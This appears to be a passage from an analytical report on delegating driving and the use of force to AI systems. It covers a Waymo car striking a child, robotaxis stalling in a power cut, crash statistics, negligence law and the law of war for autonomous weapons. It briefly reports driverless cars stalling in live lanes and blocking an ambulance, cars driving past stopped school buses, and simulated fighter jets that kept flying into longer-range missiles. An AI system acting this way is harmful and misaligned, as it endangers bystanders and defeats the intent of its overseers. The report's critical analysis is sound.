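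In Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company writes that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, by its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The post does not give the calculation, but simple physics can check whether the claim is plausible. A car's stopping distance is

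d = v·t + v² / (2a),

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its rate of braking. Assume hard braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road, and a delay of 0.2 seconds for the computer. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph then takes 5.1 metres, including the delay, so that is roughly how far away the car was when the girl appeared. The table shows what would happen over this distance at two speeds, with the computer's delay and with a delay of one second, which is realistic for an alert person.

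| Speed | Delay | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Speed after 5.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.2 s | 1.5 m | 4.1 m | 5.6 m | 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 1.0 s | 7.6 m | 4.1 m | 11.7 m | 17 mph |
| 10 mph | 0.2 s | 0.9 m | 1.4 m | 2.3 m | Stopped |
| 10 mph | 1.0 s | 4.5 m | 1.4 m | 5.9 m | 7 mph |

On these assumptions, a person driving at 17 mph with a one-second delay would have hit her before starting to brake. Waymo's figure of 14 mph implies a person who brakes as hard as the car and starts only 0.3 seconds later, so its comparison favours the human driver. Reacting faster also helps a lot, because a car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

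But the comparison assumes a speed of 17 mph. At 10 mph, the computer would have stopped almost three metres short of her, and a person with the slower reaction would have hit her at about 7 mph, nearly the speed at which the robotaxi actually hit her. In this case, slowing down in advance would have helped a human driver about as much as the computer's quick reaction helped the car, and the car could have both slowed down in advance and reacted quickly.

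(The table assumes that the girl appears at the same distance in every case. In reality, a slower car would have been further back, and since she had come from the car's left and it hit her near its right side, it would probably have missed her altogether.)

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough, including in its speed, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles around. Nobody could have predicted that this particular girl would run out from the queue of vehicles, but it was quite foreseeable that some child might. Driving past five vehicles at 10 mph instead of 17 takes only about four seconds longer.

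The collision happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, where the limit rises to 25 mph, so the car was driving well below the limit. The danger from hidden children hardly changes within 40 feet. The car may have been keeping its speed down because of the children, or it may have been accelerating normally after the turn, and comparing its speed with the limit does little to show which.

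Waymo could test whether its cars slow down in anticipation of children by comparing their speeds on this street at drop-off time and on Sundays, with similar numbers of vehicles along the road. If the cars go no slower at drop-off time, when children are likely to be among the vehicles, they are relying on reactions. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect school zones, children and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

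Remote assistance could not have prevented this collision because, at 17 mph, the car needed less than a second to cover the 5.1 metres. While the Austin car waited for its answer, another driver had time to go past. After the collision, an agent called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb.

### When stopping causes harm

Driverless cars can also stop when they shouldn't. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars remained stopped at the lights with their hazard lights flashing, and that others stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

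According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many signals out at once, these requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

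Such a system can work well for years and then fail within an hour. Suppose ten agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day 8 requests arrive each minute, and no car waits long. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. A company that plans for the average number of requests assumes that its cars will usually be unsure at different times, but a novel event affects many of them at once.

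In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the streets might have required moving them in the right order. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately. He adds that a power cut could also disable wireless communication, leaving the cars unable to request human help. In his view, a car arguably doesn't meet the industry's definition of one that can reach safety without human help if it pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not.

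A stationary car can be a serious danger in an emergency. In early 2026, a driverless car blocked an ambulance at the scene of a shooting in Austin. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within 90 seconds of arriving. The delay was short because Austin had adopted a procedure in the previous four years that let officers move such cars.

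Waymo's instruction not to hold up priority vehicles presumably exists to prevent this kind of harm, but at school buses it led cars to drive on when they should have waited. A car should also stop at a flooded lane it cannot cross. Waymo issued another recall in May 2026 because, on faster roads, its cars might detect such a lane and slow down without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). No fixed preference for stopping or going would be right for the flood, the bus and the ambulance alike, so a car that is unsure what to do still has to predict what will happen if it stops.

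After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue for remote assistance in the next power cut, but the cars will also cross more of those junctions without a person checking first. That is an improvement only if the cars are good enough at deciding when to cross.

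## What injury statistics show, and whether they justify delegating driving

A crash record covering hundreds of millions of miles shows how often a fleet hurts people, which a single incident can't show. By June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and independent researchers have also found a large reduction. This is a good reason to let the cars drive in the kinds of places where the record was collected. It is much weaker evidence that they can foresee harm in unfamiliar situations, and people disagree about whether that ability matters as long as fewer people get hurt.

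### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
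|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human rate as exact. For example, three serious crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance, still far below 58.

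The human rates come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights each district by how much its cars drive there. It also corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would be smaller but still 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

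Waymo's newest peer-reviewed study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, used the same approach for the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the study found 92% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

Critics can easily make the opposite error and overstate how often a robotaxi fleet crashes compared with human drivers. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure makes the fleet's relative crash rate look almost twice as high as it is.

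### Independent checks

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report them at all. To make the two comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. They excluded incidents in car parks and similar places, and judged that about 22% of the remaining 736 would have been reported.

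Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports that this is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% fewer. Chance alone gives an interval of roughly 60% to 76% around that figure, and the researchers' judgements add some further uncertainty.

The results differ by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for reporting crashes to the police may explain San Francisco's weak result. Another likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues counted human crashes across the whole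 urban area, including suburbs, without adjusting for the denser streets where Waymo drives most. For all four cities together, they found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's overall figure.

The agreement between these studies is only partly independent, because both use crash reports from the companies and mileage from Waymo. The wording of those reports can also mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to decide from the reports which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only 7. Human readers may do better. Injuries and airbags have their own fields on the form, so misleading wording is a bigger problem for assigning blame than for counting injuries.

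Insurance claims are less affected by underreporting, since the people making them have a strong reason to report a crash. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent models, so the advantage doesn't come mainly from comparing new robotaxis with old cars.

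All these comparisons include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA called the human standard "way too low" in a headline. Waymo can't compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. If such drivers had half the average injury rate (an invented figure), Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

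### Other operators

Outsiders can't calculate reliable crash rates for other companies. Carrier Management (2026) cites IIHS counts of crashes that would probably have been reported to police, including those with a safety driver on board: 89 for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all others. Without mileage, these counts don't show whether Zoox's low number reflects good driving or few miles driven.

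*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that all companies' automated cars drove about 187 million miles in the United States in 2025, and that over a year, incidents with injury or damage fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The mileage is partly a guess because it assumes that Waymo accounts for between 49% and 68% of the total. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025, so the fall may partly reflect the new rules.

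Because mileage data are missing, Jang compares the share of crashes of each type rather than crash rates. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In rear-end crashes serious enough to be included, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the two are equal. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was about one to seven, but there were so few crashes that it could be anywhere from zero to nearly one to two. Other companies' cars therefore probably also hit the vehicle ahead less often than they are hit from behind. These comparisons don't measure how often cars crash, so a company could have a good mix of crashes and still have far too many.

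### How many miles a comparison of deaths needs

Deaths are too rare for the fleet's record to settle the matter yet. Suppose a fleet kills people at the human rate of r deaths per mile. The chance that it kills nobody in m miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rm).

If a fleet has the same death rate as human drivers, r deaths per mile, its chance of driving m miles without a death is about e^(−rm). This chance falls to 5% when rm is about 3, so a fleet with no deaths after 3/r miles is safer than human drivers with 95% confidence. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, and between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At 1.09, the bottom of that range, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to reach that confidence.

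A fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death.

Waymo's published mileage is just short of that distance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet drove about 100 million more in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At that pace, it probably passed 275 million in July.

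But its record is not free of deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car, whose driver fled, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Each death that counts raises the distance required:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed at 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Miles needed at 1.34 |
|---|---|---|
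| 0 | 275 million | 224 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 354 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 470 million |

Leaving this death out because the robotaxi didn't cause it would mean also leaving out the deaths that human drivers were involved in but didn't cause. That would lower the human rate and raise the required distance again.

The national rate is also a poor match for a fleet's record. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths per mile, while a fleet's record counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Waymo advises against comparisons with national averages. It doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small.

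Waymo has tried to fill the gap by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replacing one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the fatal mistakes people make, but it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make, because people were driving in all the original crashes.

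### Why a low average is compatible with weak foresight

Most crashes happen because a driver didn't look, looked too late, drove too fast or had been drinking, not because the driver failed to work out the consequences of an unfamiliar situation. ConsumerAffairs (2026) quotes IIHS president David Harkey as saying that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". A machine that watches in every direction, reacts in a fraction of a second and obeys the speed limit will avoid most such crashes, even if it understands nothing about them.

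Waymo's results by type of injury crash fit this explanation:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

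The cars do best where attention and obedience to rules prevent the crash, as at a red light or on a bend. They gain least in crashes between front and rear, where the driver behind usually decides the outcome. (Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, and were hit from behind 40% less often.)

Waymo also chooses where its cars drive. These figures include no freeway driving and no cities with much snow. In May 2026, the company paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how the cars handle construction zones. In that case, people at the company anticipated the harm and avoided it by keeping the cars off those freeways.

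A machine that is good at routine driving can have far fewer injury crashes than people even if it is much worse at reasoning about unusual situations. In an invented example, 95 of every 100 injury crashes that people have come from ordinary lapses, and 5 come from situations so unusual that the driver had to work out what would happen. A machine that prevents 90% of the ordinary crashes but has three times as many of the unusual ones would have 9.5 + 15 = 24.5 crashes, about 75% fewer than people.

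The average is still evidence of some foresight, because a car that avoids 93% of pedestrian injuries must be good at predicting where people will be in the next second or two. Even if all 183 of Waymo's injury crashes came from a failure to foresee consequences, such failures would have caused less than a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers have for all reasons. So on these streets, so far, weak foresight has not caused enough crashes to cancel the benefits of attention.

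### What an average leaves out

An average injury rate covers only the miles driven so far, so it can't include harm from a fault that hasn't yet caused any. If a fault killed one person every 500 million miles on average, there would be a 58% chance of seeing no such death in Waymo's first 271 million miles.

The problem is worse when many cars share an error. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a single unfamiliar event can disrupt hundreds at once, as the San Francisco power cut did. Suppose one fleet kills one person every 100 million miles, and another drives perfectly except for an event that happens once in 10 billion miles and kills 100 people. Their average death rates are identical. After 271 million miles, though, the first fleet would have a 93% chance of having killed someone, while the second would have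 a 97% chance of having killed no one. The confidence intervals above don't account for this danger, because they assume that crashes are independent.

Software updates also make the injury statistics harder to interpret. Waymo combines the results from all its software versions, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few to assess each one. Miles driven by an old version are evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two behave alike, and an update to a fleet with an excellent record led cars to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo tests each version before release, but those tests cover the situations its engineers have thought of.

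Averages also show little about who gets hurt. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are involved in about 13% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 20% of those expected of human drivers, so the figures give no sign that robotaxis protect their passengers at the expense of people outside. But the federal data give only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash that hurts five people counts the same as one that hurts one. Waymo's main comparisons also don't separate children from adults, or people in wheelchairs from other pedestrians. If a system were unusually bad at predicting what a small group will do, the total might barely change.

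Some of the injury reduction comes from cars being empty. Jang found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside, and that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed were 95% less common than for human drivers. That answer is convincing for the overall reduction, though empty cars still prevent some injuries regardless of how well they drive.

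### Fewer injuries as a sufficient reason

Many people concerned with road safety think the injury figures justify delegating driving. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state road-safety offices. In the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he objects that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. When its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days.

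On this view, the ability to foresee harm is valuable only because it prevents harm. A person run over by a driver reading a text message gains nothing from the driver's ability to foresee the result. Five human drivers passed the school bus in Austin, and all of them presumably knew why buses have stop arms. If a machine without such knowledge hurts fewer people, insisting on a human driver means accepting more injuries to keep an ability that people often don't use.

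Delaying self-driving cars can also lead to harm. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That conclusion depends on the early cars staying safer as they spread to new places, and a fault shared across the cars could prevent that.

Cheap rides might also increase traffic. By Waymo's figures, though, a driverless mile carries about 18% of the injury risk of a human-driven one, so injuries would rise only if more than five driverless miles replaced each human-driven mile. The calculation is different for passengers who would otherwise have taken a train, because their trips replace no human driving.

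### A driver who can foresee and answer for harm

The opposing view starts from the fact that every driver imposes a risk on pedestrians and cyclists who never agreed to it. On this view, the risk is acceptable partly because the driver can recognise them as people with a claim not to be hurt, work out what to do when the usual rules fail, and be asked afterwards to justify the choice. A machine that brakes for pedestrians because braking scores well does none of this. Delegating driving to it may therefore wrong the people it endangers, even if it injures fewer of them.

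Supporters of delegation can answer that the people at risk would probably choose the safer street. Few would accept about 1,000 injury crashes instead of 183 so that they could demand an explanation from the driver. It also seems perverse to value accountability for harm above preventing it, since we hold people to account because harm matters.

But the critics' best argument is that foresight protects people in situations for which there are no statistics. A low injury rate in Phoenix doesn't show how robotaxis will perform in a snowy city, or anywhere during an earthquake. Robotaxis also injure some people who would have been safe among human drivers, even where they reduce injuries overall. Every safety measure changes who gets hurt to some extent, so this alone isn't a reason to reject robotaxis, but those people can reasonably ask whether anyone considered the danger to them.

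Engineers can foresee many of the dangers a self-driving car will face, and managers can keep it out of places where they expect trouble, so the car doesn't have to foresee those dangers itself. But in a situation that its data didn't cover and its designers didn't anticipate, the car has no help unless it can stop safely and ask.

### What negligence law expects people to foresee

The law has a practical version of this standard. To show negligence, it is generally enough that a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen the risk, even if the person who caused the harm did not. Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, propose applying the same idea to automated vehicles, using a formula known from American courts:

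B < P × L.

B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If B is less than the expected harm, P × L, a reasonable driver would have taken the precaution.

In their example, a ball rolls into the road and a child runs after it. On a quiet residential street, slowing and stopping costs 28,000 units. The expected loss from carrying on is

0.60 × 1,869,000 + 0.25 × 162,000 + 0.15 × 7,100 = 1,162,965,

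where the three terms stand for a death, a serious injury and no accident. The burden is far smaller, so Kraus and colleagues call the event foreseeable. On a busy highway, an abrupt stop could cause a deadly rear-end collision. That raises the burden to 1,878,000, while the expected loss is 868,190, so they call the same event unforeseeable.

That label is misleading, because the child on the highway is no harder to imagine. The main change is in the burden of stopping. The formula is better understood as a test of whether a precaution was reasonable, which is how lawyers more commonly use it.

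The probabilities in the example also apply only once the child is running, but the car has to decide when it has detected only the ball. If fewer than about 1 in 42 balls were followed by a child, the expected loss on the residential street would fall below 28,000, and by this formula the car could drive on. Applying the formula at that point therefore requires knowing how often children follow balls, which is the kind of knowledge at issue in this report.

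Kraus and colleagues criticise an existing approach in which manufacturers treat an event as foreseeable only if it falls within the range of their data and simulations. A company that never simulated a child chasing a ball could then call the collision unforeseeable. This would reward companies for not knowing about hazards and excuse failures in novel situations almost by definition. A reasonable-person standard avoids this because people know that children chase balls, even if the training data contains no example.

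A company that runs a fleet should arguably have to foresee more than an individual driver. If a dangerous situation arises once in 50 million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 4,000 years and can hardly be blamed for not preparing for it. A company whose cars drive 4 million miles a week should expect it about every three months. One software change would also protect the whole fleet, so the precaution would cost little per mile.

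### Gaps in responsibility

Somebody also has to answer for harm after it happens. Burton and colleagues describe a responsibility gap, in which people helped cause an injury but none of them clearly deserves the blame. People normally deserve blame only if they had control over what happened and understood its likely consequences. A passenger in a self-driving car has no control, and the manufacturer may be unable to predict or fully explain what a trained model does on a particular street.

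They distinguish this from a liability gap, in which the victim can't obtain compensation. If a taxi driver negligently injures someone, English law can make the employer pay, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If software replaces the driver, there may be no employee whose negligence the employer is liable for. The victim might then have to prove that the product was defective or that its designers were careless, which is difficult with a complex system. Burton and colleagues argue that the law should be neutral between people and technology, so that a company can't reduce its liability by replacing its drivers with software.

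The liability gap is the easier one to close, because compensation doesn't require blame. Legislators could make the operator pay for any injury its car wrongfully causes, or companies could accept this responsibility as a condition of using the roads. Either approach would also give companies a financial reason to look for dangers nobody has encountered yet.

Critics can reply that paying for an injury does not explain it, and that a rich company might treat injuries as a running cost. To narrow the responsibility gap, Burton and colleagues suggest that engineers, lawyers and experienced drivers decide difficult cases in advance, such as whether a car may break the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. This group would compare its verdict on each case with its general principles and revise one or the other until they fit. The manufacturer would then understand and control the car's behavior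 better, so it would be fairer to blame the manufacturer for harm the car does.

The responsibility gap is probably narrower for robotaxis than the term suggests. One company trains the software, monitors the cars, receives reports of every crash and can take the whole fleet off the road within hours. Its ignorance of a danger is an excuse only if reasonable effort would not have revealed the danger. After the first few school-bus violations, Waymo knew enough to be answerable for the later ones. It would have the strongest excuse for a first accident in circumstances that no sensible testing programme would have included, where its cars' ability to foresee harm is also least certain.

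## Delegating the use of force in war

A weapon has to destroy some things and spare others that may look the same, whereas a self-driving car should avoid hitting anyone. The law of war requires attackers to forecast the civilian harm from each attack, often in a setting unlike any in past records. Learned systems could make parts of that forecast, but there is very little public evidence on how well they recognise targets in unfamiliar conditions. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new rules, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to work on possible rules.

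### The attacker's duties

Many of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty whose text the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Articles 48 and 51 require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to attack only military targets. If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

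Article 57 adds precautions. Whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If two targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians less. The attacker must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

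Even an attack on a military target can be unlawful. The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57 of the Protocol, forbids any attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Gisel notes in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* that an ICRC study lists the rule as customary law. If that is right, it also binds countries that haven't ratified the Protocol, such as the United States.

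### Forecasting civilian harm

Because the rule is about expected harm, lawyers judge an attack by what the attacker could have foreseen. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. An attack can therefore be unlawful even if nobody dies, or lawful even if it kills more civilians than anyone could have predicted.

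The forecast has to include the indirect effects of an attack as well as the explosion. Gisel reports on a 2016 meeting of about 20 military, academic and government experts, who discussed an attack on a power station that supplies a hospital. They generally agreed that the attacker must consider how the power cut would affect the hospital and the supply of drinking water. One expert supposed that the commander knows the hospital has generators and a week's fuel, but not whether more fuel will arrive. The harm is then difficult to estimate, but the attacker must still take it into account.

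Experience changes what counts as foreseeable. The experts discussed the power cuts caused by bombing in the Gulf War of 1990–1991. The effects of these cuts on civilians may not have been fully foreseeable at the time, but attackers in later wars could not call such effects hypothetical. In 2003, the American-led coalition in Iraq targeted switching stations instead of power stations because switching stations are easier to repair, though one expert suggested that this was a matter of policy, not legal duty.

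The final comparison has no formula because no accepted unit covers both a dead civilian and a destroyed rocket launcher. In the negligence test discussed earlier, a computer could compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss because both are in the same units. The usual standard in war is what a reasonable military commander would decide, which Gisel describes as a value judgement on which commanders can differ in close cases. Published military manuals mostly give obvious examples, such as bombarding a whole village because of one sniper. A model trained on such examples might learn to reject the obvious cases, but it would have few close ones to learn from.

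### An invented strike

Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher has been firing at a commander's troops. At six in the evening, she sends an armed drone to search the edge of a town for the launcher and attack it without further approval from her. The drone's camera detects a truck carrying a rack of tubes, parked between a warehouse and an electrical substation.

| What the attacker must work out | What a learned system might do | What could be new to it |
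|---|---|---|
| Is this the launcher? | Compare the truck with images of launchers | A lorry carrying drainpipes, or a decoy |
| What will the warhead damage? | Predict blast and fragments from test explosions | Fuel drums inside the warehouse |
| Who is close enough to be hurt? | Estimate numbers from the type of building and the hour | Families who moved in yesterday |
| What will fail afterwards? | Trace which buildings the substation supplies, given a map of the grid | A hospital whose generators have run out of fuel |
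| What would destroying the truck achieve? | Estimate the launcher's range and rate of fire | A ceasefire that began an hour ago |
| Is the expected harm excessive? | Reject obvious cases that resemble past ones | A close case on which commanders would differ |

Recognising the truck seems to be the task best suited to a learned system, but the reliability of its alarms still depends on where it is used. Suppose that in trials the program detected 95% of launchers and mistook 1% of ordinary lorries for launchers. On a test range with 50 of each, 99% of its alarms would be correct. The town has 2 launchers and 400 lorries, so the program would raise an average of 1.9 correct alarms and 4 false ones. Only about a third of its alarms would be correct, although its error rates haven't changed. If the trials included no lorries carrying pipes, the program would probably mistake more than 1% of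 those for launchers.

Predicting the blast is easier, because the physics of explosives is the same in every town. Suppose the program correctly predicts that the warhead would kill a quarter of the people in the warehouse. It also estimates from past records that a warehouse holds one person at this hour, so its estimate is 0.25 civilian deaths.

However, shelling has driven families out of the next district, and there is washing on the loading bay and a queue of people with water cans at the gate. Someone who had never seen a warehouse used as a shelter could still work out what this probably means. Even if these clues raised the chance that 40 people were sheltering inside to only 20%, the expected number of deaths would be

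0.2 × 40 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1 × 0.25 = 2.2,

about nine times the program's estimate. As with the child's shoe under the cardboard box, a few details in the image change the right action. A program that had learned to associate water queues with shelters might get this right, but other signs of shelter may be new to it.

The last two rows of the table depend on information that isn't in the image. A launcher that is about to fire on a column of soldiers looks the same as one that has run out of rockets. The Protocol defines a military target partly by the advantage that destroying it would offer "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Better image recognition won't help if the drone has no information about the ceasefire.

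The commander could also have the drone follow the truck until it reaches an open road. Waiting might cut the expected deaths to 0.1 but leave a 30% chance that the launcher fires first. A learned system could perhaps estimate both figures, but somebody would still have to decide how much danger the commander's own soldiers should accept to protect the people in the warehouse.

### The decision to activate

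If nobody approves the individual strike, the commander makes her last decision when she activates the drone. The Turkish broadcaster A News explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. But Article 57 places its duties on those who plan or decide on an attack, so the commander has to forecast the harm for each truck the drone might target, at each moment it might strike.

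This forecast becomes less reliable with time. If an important change occurs in the area once every 50 hours on average, the chance of one is about 1% in the first half hour and 38% in the first day. The duty to call off an attack continues throughout. If she can't watch, the drone has to detect that families have arrived.

A commander can make a weapon's effects easier to predict by choosing where and for how long it operates, much as Waymo chooses where its cars drive. A weapon that defends a ship against incoming missiles for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea needs very little information about civilians. In a town, where fighting displaces people and changes how buildings are used, the same recognition program would have to handle a much wider range of situations. How much a commander can responsibly delegate therefore depends on the setting as well as the machine.

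### The missing evidence on target recognition

Armed forces publish very little about how their recognition systems perform in unfamiliar conditions. The earlier example of simulated fighter jets that kept flying into longer-range missiles illustrates the danger, but it provides no measurements of how these systems perform.

News from battlefields doesn't supply the missing information. Activists cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that some armies have already used armed drones that can strike targets independently, though not yet widely. A News notes that public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

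Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report relaying The Guardian, states that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. But a system that proposes targets for people to approve isn't an autonomous weapon, and the number of strikes doesn't show how often the system errs. To calculate an error rate, outsiders would need to know how many targets the software misidentified and how many civilian objects it correctly left alone.

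A program would have to judge about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake before anyone could be 95% confident that it misidentifies fewer than 1 in 1,000 (the arithmetic is the same as for deaths per mile). The result would apply only to vehicles and conditions like those in the test.

A better test of foresight would adapt the one with the cardboard box and the shoe. The tester could show the program a lorry carrying rocket tubes and the same lorry carrying drainpipes, or a soldier aiming a rifle and the same soldier with his hands up. Armies have reason to keep the results secret, since an enemy who learned which disguises work would use them. Independent testers could perhaps examine the systems in confidence, but the public would have to trust their summary.

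### What driving can stand in for

Weapons probably interpret images with networks similar to those in self-driving cars, so evidence from those cars is somewhat relevant. Uber's software kept changing its label for the same woman, and poor camera images made household robots more dangerous. Smoke, dust and damaged sensors would probably cause similar problems for weapons.

But driving can't provide an error rate for weapons, and it probably understates the problem of novelty, because other road users rarely try to fool a robotaxi. In war, the enemy studies which cues the weapon responds to and changes them. The Protocol expressly permits camouflage and decoys but forbids fighters to pretend to be civilians in order to kill, injure or capture their opponents. An attacker may encounter both kinds of deception. The best predictor of next month's targets may therefore be how the enemy reacts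 to this month's attacks, which past images don't show.

A car can treat every person as someone to avoid, but a weapon that targets people has to separate those it may lawfully attack from those it may not. Under the Protocol, a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier gains it by clearly surrendering. A person can therefore move from one group to the other within seconds without changing clothes, so appearance often doesn't show which group they are in.

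Mistakes may also be harder to learn from. Investigators can usually compare a robotaxi's records with what happened in a crash, but a strike often destroys both the weapon and the evidence. If the army records a burned-out lorry as a destroyed launcher, engineers may train the next version to make the same mistake.

Holding fire is often a safer fallback for a weapon than stopping in traffic is for a car. A weapon that attacked only when it was nearly certain would make fewer mistaken attacks, provided its confidence was reliable in new conditions. Holding fire can still lead to deaths if the target is a launcher that then fires.

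### Unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people

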